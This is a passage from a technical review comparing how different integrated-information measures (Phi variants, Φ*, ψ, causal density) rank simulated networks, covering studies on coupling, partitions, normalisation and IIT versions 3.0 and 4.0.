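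The disagreement over B is harder to dismiss. At a spectral radius of 0.5, B had 0.2502 nats of whole-minus-sum Phi, almost twice as much as the two-way ring. But at 0.9, B ranks below D on both ΦG and ψ.

### Why a simple ring comes out on top

F, the plainest of the six networks, surprisingly has the highest value on four measures and scores above two networks optimized for integration. Much of this is due to the scaling, which fixes the spectral radius. That makes the largest eigenvalue equal in absolute size across networks but lets the other seven vary. A, D and F are regular enough for exact calculation by hand, and in such networks each eigenvalue λ adds −½ ln(1 − |λ|²) to the time-delayed mutual information. All eight eigenvalues of F have an absolute size of 0.9. D has two of 0.9, four of 0.64 and two of zero, while A has one of 0.9 and seven of 0.13.

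| | A | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each link | 0.129 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Time-delayed mutual information (nats) | 0.89 | 2.70 | 6.64 |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi (nats) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 1.66 |
| Stochastic interaction (nats) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.66 |

Each node of F has one input, which can be as strong as 0.9, while each node of A has seven inputs that have to share the same total strength. The nodes of A also respond to nearly the same sum of inputs, so they become correlated and each half of the network largely predicts itself.

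The order changes under a different rule for making networks comparable. When Barrett and Seth gave every link a strength of 0.25, the two-way ring had 0.128 nats of whole-minus-sum Phi and the one-way ring 0.065. They remark that this is to be expected, since the two-way ring has twice as many links. If we instead scale both rings to a spectral radius of 0.5, the two-way ring stays at 0.128, because its two inputs of 0.25 already add up to 0.5. The links of the one-way ring double in strength, and its Phi rises to 0.288. The same measure can therefore rank either ring higher, depending on whether we equalise the links or the spectral radius. IIT assigns Φ to a system as it is, so it gives no reason to equalise anything. Experimenters scale the networks to isolate the effect of wiring.

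### Total information and integrated information

Time-delayed mutual information measures how well a network's state predicts its later state, not how integrated the network is. Yet it ranks the six networks in the same order as ΦG and ψ, and it matches all six measures on the 11 pairs of networks that they order unanimously. The measures' agreement may therefore reflect total predictive information, which differs more than sevenfold between networks A and F.

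A network with high total information but no integration can distinguish between the two explanations. One example is eight nodes with no links between them, each of which keeps 0.9 of its own previous value. The spectral radius is 0.9 and the time-delayed mutual information is 6.64 nats, the same as in F. Whole-minus-sum Phi, stochastic interaction, Φ*, ΦG and causal density are all zero, as they should be. These five measures therefore respond to something other than total information, and much of their agreement with it in the table comes from the choice of networks.

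ψ fails this test, because its Gaussian formula subtracts only what the more informative half provides. Each half of the unconnected system provides 3.32 nats, so ψ is 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 nats, although the halves have nothing to do with each other. ψ for the one-way ring is also 3.32 nats, by the same subtraction. The formula treats the two halves' information as overlapping because the amounts are equal, even though each half's information concerns different nodes.

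Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that Barrett derived this formula for a single target variable and that they extended it so they could calculate ψ. For discrete systems they give another definition, by Griffith and Christof Koch. In a ring of two-state nodes that each copy their predecessor with occasional errors, that definition makes ψ zero, because each node depends on only one other and there is nothing to combine. F, which ranks highest by ψ, would then have the lowest possible value. The agreement between ψ and time-delayed mutual information in the table is therefore partly a product of the formula, and it is weak evidence about synergy.

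### The comparison with small-world structure

Mediano and colleagues also compared the rankings with the small-world index. This index is high when a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other and any node can reach any other in a few steps, compared with a random network of the same link density. Many researchers take this structure as a sign of complexity. Mediano and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of around −0.4 between the index and each of time-delayed mutual information, ΦG, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that more structurally complex networks integrate less information.

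The printed ranks do not give that figure. The squared rank differences add up to 42 for time-delayed mutual information, ΦG and ψ, so ρ = 1 − 252/210 = −0.2 for each. For Φ* they add up to 34, so ρ is 0.03. Mediano and colleagues may have used the wrong row, since the average correlation between nodes has a ρ of −0.37 with each of the first three measures. But this is a guess, and it would not explain the figure for Φ*, for which that row gives −0.03.

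The ρ of −0.2 between ΦG and the small-world index depends on one network, F, which ranks last on the index and first on ΦG. F contributes 25 of the 42 in the sum of squared rank differences, and without it ρ is +0.4. Of the 15 pairs of networks, ΦG and ψ each order seven the same way as the small-world index, and the other four measures each order eight. The table therefore shows almost no relation between small-world structure and integrated information.

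### Weaker coupling

Mediano and colleagues note, in the preprint as well as the published article, that the scaling puts B and C at a disadvantage. Barrett and Seth bred them at a spectral radius of 0.5, and the note states that at this value B and C have the highest whole-minus-sum Phi of the six. Barrett and Seth's own figures, with the one-way ring added by hand calculation, cover five of the networks:

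| At spectral radius 0.5 (nats) | C | F | B | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.250 | 0.128 | 0.080 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.301 | 0.288 | 0.265 | 0.139 | 0.089 |

The note seems to be right about C but wrong about B, which comes third. B won only among networks whose nodes each have two inputs of 0.25, and F, with its single input of 0.5, was not eligible. (Barrett and Seth searched uneven splits too, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.)

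At this weaker coupling, whole-minus-sum Phi and stochastic interaction order all ten pairs alike. If every link is strengthened in proportion, to a coupling of 0.9, they disagree about whether C or F ranks higher. This happens because the gap between the two measures depends on how correlated the nodes are. The nodes of F are uncorrelated at any coupling strength, so both measures give F the same value, which is 1.66 nats at 0.9. The nodes of C become more correlated as the coupling grows, and by 0.9 its stochastic interaction is above 1.66 nats while its whole-minus-sum Phi is below.

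### Random networks and shared noise

For a broader test, Mediano and colleagues generated random eight-node networks. They included each possible link with a fixed probability, the density, and again scaled the result to a spectral radius of 0.9. They averaged each measure over 50 networks for every combination of density and noise correlation.

As density increased, five of the measures rose to a peak and then fell, because at a fixed spectral radius extra links make every link weaker. ΦG kept rising, so it tends to rank a dense network above a moderately dense one where the other five would do the reverse. The six hand-picked networks don't show this pattern. Among them, ΦG ranks the fully connected network last and F, which has a seventh as many links, first. A likely reason for the difference is that sparse random networks often contain groups of nodes with few links between them, which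 a ring never does.

Correlating the noise changed the measures in different directions, and the direction for a given measure was not always the same as in the two-node model or in network C:

| Effect of more shared noise | Two nodes | Network C | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interaction | rises | rises | rises |
| Causal density | falls | falls slightly | falls |
| Φ* | falls | falls slightly | rises |
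| ψ | falls | rises slightly | falls |
| ΦG | no change | rises slightly | rises |
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | falls below zero | stays positive | falls |

Stochastic interaction and causal density must rank the six networks identically when the noise is independent, but they respond to shared noise in opposite ways in all three settings. Φ* and ψ both fall with shared noise in the two-node model, but on random networks Φ* rises while ψ still falls.

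This is compatible with another finding in the article, reported without figures, that the ranking barely changes on any measure except whole-minus-sum Phi when all six networks receive equally correlated noise. Correlated noise can shift every network's value a long way without changing the order, as long as it shifts them all together. The order can change when one network's noise is more correlated than another's.

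The exception probably arises because whole-minus-sum Phi subtracts the information that both halves carry once for each half. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) proposes a revised version that adds this overlap back once. In a two-node system with strongly correlated noise, the revised measure tends to zero, much as Φ* and causal density do, instead of becoming negative.

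Mediano and colleagues then sampled random networks with mixed densities and noise correlations and plotted each measure against the average correlation between nodes. They reasoned that a measure of complexity should be low both when the nodes are independent and when they all move together. Φ*, ψ, ΦG and causal density were highest at intermediate correlations. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation and whole-minus-sum Phi mostly fell, so these two measures will often rank a weakly and a strongly correlated network in opposite orders, although they ranked 13 of the 15 pairs among the six networks in the same order.

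These analyses report averages and trends, not ranks, so one can't calculate τ from them. A rank correlation between each pair of measures over several hundred random networks would be better evidence than the table of six.

### Systems that are integrated in different ways

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Beyond integrated information* that the measures behave differently "not only in practice, but also in principle", and are not just rough estimates of one quantity. They break the information that passes from a two-part system's past to its future into 16 components, according to whether it is in one part, in both, or only in the two together, before and after the step. Each of the four measures they examined (whole-minus-sum Phi, ψ, ΦG and causal density) responds to a different combination of these components.

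Three of their examples illustrate this, each with two nodes that are either 0 or 1. In the copying system, the second node takes the first node's previous value, and the first node is set by a fresh coin flip. In the comparing system, the first node becomes 1 if the two nodes differed and 0 if they matched, and the second is set by a coin flip. In the parity system, both nodes are set randomly, but the number of 1s stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even.

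In all three, the whole carries one bit about its past and neither node alone carries any about its own past, so whole-minus-sum Phi is 1 bit each time. The definitions of ψ and causal density give different results:

| In bits | Copying | Comparing | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Phi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ψ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal density | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

ψ is zero for copying because the first node's past is enough to predict the second node, with nothing to combine. Causal density is zero for parity because neither node's past helps to predict the other node, and only the pair as a whole has a predictable future. ψ therefore ranks the parity system above the copying system, causal density ranks the copying system above the parity system, and whole-minus-sum Phi ranks them equal. These values are exact, so estimation error can't explain the disagreement.

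## Tests against the theory's own Phi on 2,032 small networks

The comparisons so far are only between the substitutes. In 2019 Nilsen and colleagues tested whether the substitutes track the theory's own Phi, which they computed for 2,032 small networks using version 3.0 of the theory.

### How version 3.0 arrives at a value

In a ring of three nodes, A sends to B, B to C and C back to A, and each node switches on exactly when the node before it was on.

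*The transition table.* One sets the network into each of its eight possible states and records which state follows. All eight count equally.

The candidate system is the set of nodes we choose to examine. We hold every node outside it in its current state. Oizumi and colleagues call these outside nodes background conditions. We begin with the whole ring, so no nodes are outside it.

Any group of nodes in the candidate system may be a mechanism. Its present state limits the possible past and future states of some set of nodes, called its purview. Two probability distributions, one for the previous step and one for the next, describe these limits and make up the mechanism's cause-effect repertoire. For example, if A is on now, C was certainly on one step ago and B will certainly be on one step from now. If A's state were unknown, each of these would have a probability of one half.

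To measure how integrated a mechanism is, one cuts connections between it and its purview and measures how far the two distributions move. The earth mover's distance multiplies the probability that has to shift by the number of nodes whose state would change. Cutting A off shifts half of the probability for one node, so the distance is 0.5 for the past and 0.5 for the future. The mechanism's own integrated information, φ, is the lower of the two values under the cut that changes the distributions least. A and B as a pair specify only what each specifies alone, so a cut can separate them without changing the distributions, and the pair's φ is zero. The ring therefore has three irreducible mechanisms, its single nodes. A mechanism together with its best purview and its φ is called a concept.

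*Cuts through the system.* One divides the nodes into two groups and replaces the signals from the first group to the second with noise, leaving the signals in the other direction intact. Noise on the link from A to B leaves A without an effect and B without a cause, so both of their concepts disappear and only C's survives. Each lost concept adds to the loss its φ times the total distance of its two distributions from uninformative ones, which is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the total loss is 1. Every one-way cut through the ring breaks at least one link, so no cut gives a smaller loss, and Φ is 1.

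According to the theory, the set of nodes with the highest Φ is the one that has the experience. This set is called the complex, and to find it, one repeats the calculation for every other set of nodes. Without C, A and B are linked in only one direction, so their Φ is zero. The same is true of the other pairs, so the whole ring is the complex.

A longer ring of the same kind also has a Φ of 1, because cutting one link still removes two concepts. A network of six nodes has 63 sets of nodes to examine in each of its 64 states. The largest set alone has 63 possible mechanisms, each with 63 possible purviews in the past and 63 in the future.

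### The networks and their recordings

Nilsen and colleagues generated their networks at random, with three to six nodes each. A node switched on if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones. The chance of a link between any two nodes ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, and the chance that a link was inhibitory ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. No network was a relabelled copy of another. There were 131 networks with three nodes, 675 with four, 866 with five and 360 with six, and the analysis covered 61,224 states. To save time, they ran the substitute measures on only 309 of the six-node networks, which left 1,981 networks for those comparisons.

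These networks contain no randomness, so each one soon reaches a fixed state or repeats a cycle if left alone. Nilsen and colleagues therefore started every network from each of its possible states and recorded what followed, much as experimenters stimulate a brain with magnetic pulses and record the response. This favoured the dynamical measures by giving them data on each network's full range of behaviour, which a recording of ordinary activity would not provide. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* simulated neurons that accumulate input until they fire, and found no relationship between the network's activity and its Φ. It concluded that one cannot reliably estimate Φ from spontaneous activity.

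### How closely the substitutes followed peak Phi

Nilsen and colleagues first tried shortcuts for computing Φ. One considers only the system cuts that separate a single node from the rest, and another assumes that a cut never creates new concepts. Both correlated with Φ at 0.999, so they hardly change the order. But both still need the full transition table, and their computing time still grows exponentially, so they make the calculation feasible only for slightly larger networks.

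The other substitutes are different calculations, three of which are new here. The number of reachable states is how many states a network can enter from at least one state. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard the recorded activity is to compress. Coalition entropy measures how varied the recorded states are. The table gives Spearman correlations with peak Φ, the highest Φ a network reaches in any state. For the last column, Nilsen and colleagues left out the networks whose peak Φ was exactly 0 or 1.

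| | Calculated from | All networks | Without 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Phi 2.0 | transition table | 0.838 | below 0.616 |
| Peak Phi 2.5 | transition table | 0.832 | below 0.616 |
| Reachable states | transition table | 0.827 | 0.703 |
| Φ* | activity | 0.816 | 0.698 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | activity | 0.722 | 0.616 |
| Variance of the nodes | transition table | 0.718 | below 0.616 |
| Coalition entropy | activity | 0.711 | below 0.616 |
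| Stochastic interaction | activity | 0.537 | below 0.537 |
| Mutual information | activity | 0.306 | below 0.306 |

Phi 2.0 is Balduzzi and Tononi's measure from 2008, and Phi 2.5 is a hybrid that considers effects as well as causes. The "below" entries follow from two statements in the article, that every one of these correlations fell and that Lempel-Ziv complexity then came third. (The key to the article's table would make the 0.838 a Pearson correlation, but the text gives it as Spearman, and the key's letters appear to be off by one.)

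Of the six dynamical measures compared in the previous two sections, this test included only Φ* and stochastic interaction. Φ* did much better, probably because stochastic interaction also includes the information that the parts share at a single moment. Mutual information did worst of all.

If the measures followed a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), a Spearman correlation of 0.82 would mean that two measures order about 81 per cent of pairs of networks alike. A correlation of 0.70 would correspond to 75 per cent, and 0.54 to 69 per cent. These percentages are only an illustration, because the real data are far from normal, with most of the networks having a peak Φ of 0 or 1.

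Two substitutes can also both correlate well with Φ but only weakly with each other. The number of reachable states correlates with peak Φ at 0.827, and Φ* does at 0.816. Given those figures, the correlation between the two substitutes could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1. For Φ* and stochastic interaction, the possible range is from slightly below zero to 0.93.

### What the zeros and ones contribute

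The networks at 0 divide without loss, and those at 1 are typically simple one-way rings like the one above. The wiring diagram does not always show which is which. A node with only inhibitory inputs can never switch on, so it contributes nothing to a loop that passes through it. One of the article's examples has loops in its wiring but no loop of excitatory links, and its Φ is zero.

A substitute measure can correlate highly with Φ just by sorting networks into broad classes. Suppose a third of the networks had a Φ of 0, a third had a Φ of 1 and a third had various higher values. A substitute that put the three groups in the right order, but shuffled the networks within each group at random, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Φ, yet it would be useless for comparing two networks from the top group. The real substitutes did better than this when networks with a Φ of 0 or 1 were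 removed, since Φ* and the number of reachable states still correlated with Φ at about 0.70. Peak Phi 2.0, however, fell from first place to fourth or lower.

Network size may also account for part of the agreement. The correlations pool all four sizes, so a measure that only tracks size could still correlate with Φ. Mean Φ rose from 0.015 in three-node networks to 0.386 in six-node networks, and the maximum number of reachable states doubles with each added node, from 8 to 64. Nilsen and colleagues equalised the amount of recorded data across sizes, which removes one effect of size from the measures computed from activity.

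### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

For most of the substitute measures, nearly all networks with low scores had a low Φ, while the Φ of networks with high scores ranged from low to high. The exceptions were stochastic interaction, mutual information and coalition entropy.

The number of reachable states shows how this pattern can arise. If many different states lead to the same next state, the current state gives little information about the previous one. Mechanisms then have weak causes, and average Φ can't be high. Having few reachable states therefore limits Φ, but having many doesn't guarantee that Φ comes close to its limit. A one-way ring of six nodes can reach all 64 of its states, and its Φ is 1. Two separate rings of three nodes can also reach 64 states between them, and each ring has a Φ of 1 on its own.

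Lempel-Ziv complexity has the same weakness, because noise is as hard to compress as the activity of an intricate, integrated system. Nilsen and colleagues found two clusters of networks when they compared Φ* with peak Φ. In one, the two measures rose together roughly linearly. In the other, Φ* was high, Φ was low, and the two had no visible relation.

This is why they consider Φ*, the number of reachable states and, to a lesser degree, Lempel-Ziv complexity useful for comparing groups of networks but unreliable for individual ones. Suppose that networks with low scores all have a Φ near 0, while the Φ values of those with high scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Fifty high scorers will then average close to 1, clearly more than fifty low scorers. But of two high scorers with different scores, either may have the higher Φ. Averaging also works only if the groups contain a similar mix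 of networks. Fifty long rings would have high scores and a Φ of 1 each, and adding more rings would not correct the error. The evidence is therefore weakest for judging which of two particular systems has more integrated information.

### Feed-forward networks

In a feed-forward network, signals never return to where they started. If A sends to B and B sends to C, for example, nothing travels back to A. Version 3.0 of the theory cuts a system in one direction at a time, so one permitted cut blocks signals from B and C to A. Since there are no such signals, the cut changes nothing and Φ is zero. Φ is zero for any feed-forward network, however large or complex, because there is always a cut that blocks only a direction in which no signals travel.

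The substitutes use other cuts. Phi 2.0 cuts in both directions at once, and Φ* and stochastic interaction separate the parts completely, so losing a one-way link affects all three. For example, one node in the previous section's copying system takes the other's previous value. Whole-minus-sum Phi, stochastic interaction and Φ* are all 1 bit for this system, but IIT's own Phi is 0.

This difference in cuts can reverse a ranking. If two other nodes copy each other, each with a 25 per cent chance of error, each link carries 0.19 bits. All three dynamical measures add the two links together and give the loop about 0.38 bits. They rank the perfect one-way link well above this noisy loop, whereas IIT ranks the loop higher because only the loop has any Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the difference in cuts may partly explain why high scores predict so little. This difference also inflates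 the values for rings, because separating the parts of a ring breaks at least two links, while IIT needs to break only one.

Earlier versions of the theory also gave positive values to feed-forward networks. Jois and Nagaraj (2017), in *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, compared the Phi of IIT 1.0 with a measure based on compression, which records a network's response to random inputs and asks how much effort it takes to compress. They used five networks of eight nodes:

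| | Phi 1.0 | Compression-based Phi |
|---|---|---|
| One-way path | 10.13 | 4.33 |
| One-way ring | 20.25 | 4.33 |
| Two-way ring | 40.51 | 4.33 |
| Star, centre sends to all | 10.82 | 4.33 |
| Star, all send to centre | 10.82 | 0.62 |

The path and both stars are feed-forward, so version 3.0 would give them a Φ of zero. Phi 1.0 gives the path half the value of the one-way ring, while the compression-based measure gives both the same value. The two measures rank two of the ten pairs of networks in the same order and one in the opposite order. The other seven pairs are tied on at least one measure. Kendall's τ, corrected for ties, is 0.17.

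Jois and Nagaraj defend the ties by arguing that the first four networks are all connected and their nodes equally unpredictable, so the networks should integrate the same amount of information. According to IIT, this argument overlooks whether signals return. Their measure also gave the same value to a random network with about half of all possible links and to a fully connected one, so it could not rank dense networks either. Each of these values comes from a single simulation.

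In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units with 0.28 bits of integrated information and a feed-forward chain with none. After a fixed delay, both networks give the same outputs for the same inputs with the same probabilities, so setting the input and reading that output cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. The researchers also proved that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it in this way.

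Recordings from inside the network can distinguish the two. In He and colleagues' example, readings from one interior unit favour the correct network by odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and readings from all four units reach those odds after about four trials. Internal activity therefore provides enough evidence for a measure to identify the chain. Φ* and stochastic interaction give feed-forward networks positive values because of their formulas, not because this evidence is missing.

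### Peak Phi and Phi in a given state

Nilsen and colleagues could test the dynamical measures only against peak Φ, whereas IIT assigns an experience to a system in its current state.

Even within the theory, a network's peak Φ can differ greatly from its Φ in a single state. When Nilsen and colleagues estimated peak Φ from one randomly chosen state, the estimates had a correlation of 0.688 with the actual peaks. The correlation rose to 0.859 with five states and 0.893 with fifteen. A substitute that reproduced peak Φ perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.69 with a network's Φ in a randomly chosen state.

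Phi 2.0 has a value for each state, so Nilsen and colleagues could compare it with Φ state by state. The correlation was 0.622, compared with 0.838 for the networks' peak values. For Phi 2.5, the state-by-state correlation was 0.473, compared with 0.832 for the peaks. Two versions of the same theory thus agree moderately well on which network can reach a higher Phi, but much less well on which state has a higher value.

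The most likely cause of the disagreement is the concepts. Version 3.0 builds Φ from what every subset of nodes specifies, and none of the substitutes does this. *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation* points out another difference, which is that version 3.0 searches through all of a system's subsystems, while version 2.0 treats the entire system as one entity. The search can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Nilsen and colleagues also calculated version 3.0 without it, by assuming that the complex was always the whole network, and the result still correlated with Φ at 0.936 state by state. Phi 2.0's neglect of effects doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Phi 2.5 includes effects and does worse.

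Experimenters may want yet another quantity, the average of Φ over time, which weights each state by how often it occurs. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* used this average. A network that almost never enters its highest-Φ state can have a high peak Φ but a low average over time.

### Evolved networks

An earlier experiment, which Nilsen and colleagues compare with their own, used networks that had evolved under selection for high Φ instead of random ones. The networks controlled 56 small simulated agents, and their nodes could perform general logical operations, not just add up inputs. After an adjustment for network size, mean Φ had a Pearson correlation of 0.668 with the number of reachable states and 0.452 with the variance of the nodes. In the 46 agents with working sensors, its correlation with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of activity evoked by varied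 inputs was 0.406.

These figures are lower than the 0.827, 0.718 and 0.722 for random networks. Nilsen and colleagues concluded that the type of network was the likely reason. They found that using mean instead of peak Φ made little difference in their own data, and they also ruled out the use of the whole network in place of the complex as the cause.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Selection for high Φ had removed the networks that divide without loss, which supply many of the easy comparisons in a random sample. When Nilsen and colleagues removed the zeros and ones from their own sample, the correlation for reachable states fell to 0.703, close to 0.668. The two coefficients are of different kinds, so little can be concluded from the remaining difference. For Lempel-Ziv complexity, a larger gap remains, 0.616 against 0.406.

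### Comparisons with version 4.0

All of these tests used versions of the theory that its proponents have since replaced. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* uses a second quantity, system phi (φₛ), to determine which set of units forms the complex, then calculates Φ for that complex alone.

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) defines φₛ. One first finds the past state and the future state about which the system's current state specifies the most information. For each way of cutting the system, one then measures how much less strongly it specifies each of these states and takes the smaller loss. The system's φₛ is the loss under its weakest cut. Unlike in version 3.0, the calculation does not involve concepts, the cut may create more than two parts, and the weakest cut is the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections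 it severs.

The two quantities can rank systems differently. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, a single unit that strongly excites itself has a φₛ of 0.49, while a cluster of five interconnected units has a φₛ of 0.12. But the cluster has 31 subsets that could contribute to Φ, while the single unit has only one. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, one network splits into three small modules. Each module has a higher φₛ than any set of units that overlaps it, but a low Φ.

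The rule for choosing the weakest cut can also change an order abruptly. For example, one cut through a system might sever eight possible connections and make a difference of 0.80, while another severs three and makes a difference of 0.33. The first makes less difference per connection, 0.10 against 0.11, so φₛ is 0.80. If strengthening the system raises the first cut's difference to 0.96, or 0.12 per connection, the second cut becomes the weakest and φₛ drops to 0.33. He and colleagues, who chose cuts by the same kind of rule, found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks, and 99 per cent of them changed the value by at least a quarter. In one case, a tiny change in a single unit lowered the value from 1.13 to 0.33 bits but altered the full set of causes and effects by only 0.02 per cent. A measure that varies smoothly with the strength of the connections can't jump like this, so it must sometimes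 rank two nearly identical systems differently from φₛ.

No one appears to have repeated the test on random networks with values from version 4.0. In the closest comparison, *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2024), Langer, van Oostrum and Ay trained simulated agents to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent had an internal model of its surroundings with two, three or four two-state nodes, and there were 1,000 agents for each number of nodes. They calculated Φ for versions 3.0 and 4.0, φₛ, and two simpler measures. One of these, Φ_T, adds up the information that flows into each node from the others, so it is closely related to stochastic interaction and causal density. The other, multi-information, is the total statistical dependence among the model's internal states, observations and actions.

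Φ from version 4.0 correlated with Φ from version 3.0 and with φₛ, and more weakly with Φ_T and multi-information. Langer and colleagues show the coefficients only in a chart. They consider even a weak correlation surprising, given how different the calculations are, and take it as a sign of some consistency in the theory. The comparison did not include Φ*, ψ or ΦG. The agents had at most four nodes because the calculations for versions 3.0 and 4.0 required so much computation.

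Langer and colleagues mainly asked whether agents that predict their observations better also have more integrated information, and the answer depended on the measure. In the four-node agents, Φ_T and multi-information rose strongly as prediction error fell, and Φ from version 3.0 followed the same trend less closely. The correlations between the theory's own measures and the prediction error at each moment were between 0 and −0.3 for version 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for Φ in version 4.0, and around 0 for φₛ.

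## Changing the partition or the coupling strength

The disagreements so far came mostly from the formulas, but anyone who applies a formula also has to decide how to divide each system and how strong to make its links. For example, equalising link strength instead of spectral radius reversed the order of two eight-node rings. Two researchers can therefore use the same formula on the same networks and still rank them differently.

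### Correcting for uneven cuts

Integrated information is normally defined as the information lost across the weakest cut, the one that loses the least. Cutting off a small part usually loses little information, even when the network has no weak point. If twelve nodes all influence each other equally, cutting off one node severs 22 one-way links, while separating two halves severs 72, so the search for the weakest cut will usually isolate a single node. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, object that such cuts usually have little functional relevance.

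The usual remedy is normalisation, which means dividing the loss across each cut by a number that is larger for even cuts, choosing the cut with the lowest quotient, and reporting the undivided loss across that cut. Toker and Sommer divide by the entropy of whichever part has less entropy. For twelve nodes that are alike and uncorrelated, this entropy is six times as large when the cut separates two halves as when it separates one node from the rest. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) keeps version 4.0's rule of dividing by the number of possible connections across the cut, and treats that number as the largest loss the cut could produce. For the same two cuts, made in both directions, the number of possible connections is 72 for the halves and 22 for the single node, a ratio of only 3.3.

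These rules can rank two networks in opposite orders. Here are two invented networks of twelve nodes:

| | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when one node is cut off | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Loss when the halves are separated | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Value without normalisation | 0.10 | 0.20 | Q |
| Value when dividing by entropy | 0.40 | 0.30 | P |
| Value when dividing by connections | 0.10 | 0.30 | Q |

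Normalisation also causes the abrupt jumps that He and colleagues found in φₛ. The chosen cut changes when two cuts have the same quotient. Their losses then have the same ratio as their divisors, so the jump is bigger when the divisors differ more. Under the entropy rule, for example, strengthening the links between P's halves would raise P's value to 0.60, six times the loss from cutting off one node, and then drop it to 0.10. Without normalisation the value would not jump, because the smallest of several continuously changing losses also changes continuously.

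The entropy rule has another weakness. The entropy of a continuous signal depends on the units of the recording, while the six dynamical measures do not. Take four channels with variance 1, in two pairs with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. Suppose that cutting off one channel loses 0.20 nats and separating the pairs loses 0.32. The divisors are 1.42 and 2.01, so the single-channel cut has the lower quotient (0.141 against 0.159) and the value is 0.20. If the units are a tenth the size, the divisors become 3.72 and 6.61, so separating the pairs has the lower quotient (0.048 against 0.054) and the value is 0.32. In large enough units, the entropies become negative. Scaling every channel to variance 1 makes the result reproducible, but that choice of scale is also a convention.

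*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) questions whether to normalise at all. If the goal is to measure how far a system is from being reducible to any set of parts, cuts that remove one node are legitimate and need no correction, and P has little integrated information because one of its nodes is barely connected. If the goal is to find the system's modules, that node matters little, and faster methods exist. IIT can also leave the barely connected node out of the complex, whereas the dynamical measures usually treat the whole recording as the system.

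### Three partitions of random networks

Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, tested how much the partition matters in practice. They generated 15 random networks with 12 nodes and 50 links each, scaled them to a spectral radius of 0.9, and simulated 20 recordings of 3,000 steps from each. On these they calculated Φ* and an autoregressive version of whole-minus-sum Phi, which estimates predictive information from the errors of a linear regression. They evaluated both measures across three partitions:

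- the best split into two parts (they discuss this as a split into equal halves, but their formula covers uneven splits too)
- modules, which are groups of nodes with denser connections inside the group than outside it, identified from correlations in the activity
- single nodes, with every node as its own part

They added causal density, which needs no partition, for a total of seven measures.

Their main test has a known right answer. They cut each network in half in all 462 possible ways, simulated 20 recordings from each cut version, and checked whether a measure was significantly higher for the intact network. Causal density detected the most cuts. No partition was best for both whole-minus-sum Phi and Φ*. Whole-minus-sum Phi detected more cuts with modules or single nodes than with the best split, while Φ* detected more with the best split or single nodes than with modules. The result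 for whole-minus-sum Phi is odd because searching over two-way splits should help detect a two-way cut.

All the measures were more reliable on networks where they gave high values for integration. Sampling error probably explains much of this. Toker and Sommer measured prediction over ten steps, and at a spectral radius of 0.9 even the most persistent pattern of activity shrinks to about a third of its strength in that time. In a weakly integrated network, the difference between the intact and cut versions may be too small to detect in 3,000 steps.

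They then compared the measures' average values on the intact networks. For a second sample of 100 networks, they left out the best split to save time.

| Pearson correlation | 15 networks | 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Φ\* with whole-minus-sum Phi* | | |
| Both on single nodes | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both on modules | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Both on the best split | 0.03 | |
| *Whole-minus-sum Phi with itself* | | |
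| Single nodes and modules | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Best split and modules | 0.59 | |
| Best split and single nodes | 0.10 | |
| *Φ\* with itself* | | |
| Single nodes and modules | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Best split and modules | 0.58 | |
| Best split and single nodes | 0.91 | |

On single nodes, the two formulas give nearly interchangeable values, with a correlation of 0.96 (95 per cent interval 0.88 to 0.99). Whole-minus-sum Phi calculated on single nodes has almost no correlation with whole-minus-sum Phi calculated on the best split (0.10, with an interval from about −0.43 to 0.58). Fifteen networks is a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is too large to be chance.

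The same change of partition barely affects Φ* (0.91), so the partition may not always matter more than the formula. The exception is whole-minus-sum Phi on the best split, possibly because it can be negative. Normalisation is meant to favour even cuts by dividing their losses by a larger number. This lowers a positive loss but brings a negative one closer to zero, so when losses are negative, the search for the lowest quotient favours uneven cuts. It may then select the cut with the most overlapping information rather than the one with the weakest links.

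The larger sample, of 100 networks, gives a clearer comparison. Measures correlate at 0.88 and 0.96 when they differ only in formula, but at 0.65 and 0.67 when they differ only in partition. All five measures correlate significantly with each other, and the lowest correlation is 0.24, between causal density and Φ* on modules.

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the values come to a straight line, so they are only indirect evidence about order. Suppose four systems have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 on one measure and 3, 2, 1 and 10 on another. The Pearson correlation is 0.92 because both measures put the last system far above the rest. But the two measures give the same order for only three of the six pairs of systems, so Kendall's τ is 0. If the values followed a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.96 would mean the same order for about 91 per cent of pairs,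 0.65 for 73 per cent and 0.24 for 58 per cent. Toker and Sommer don't report rank correlations for these networks.

### Near-ties in larger networks

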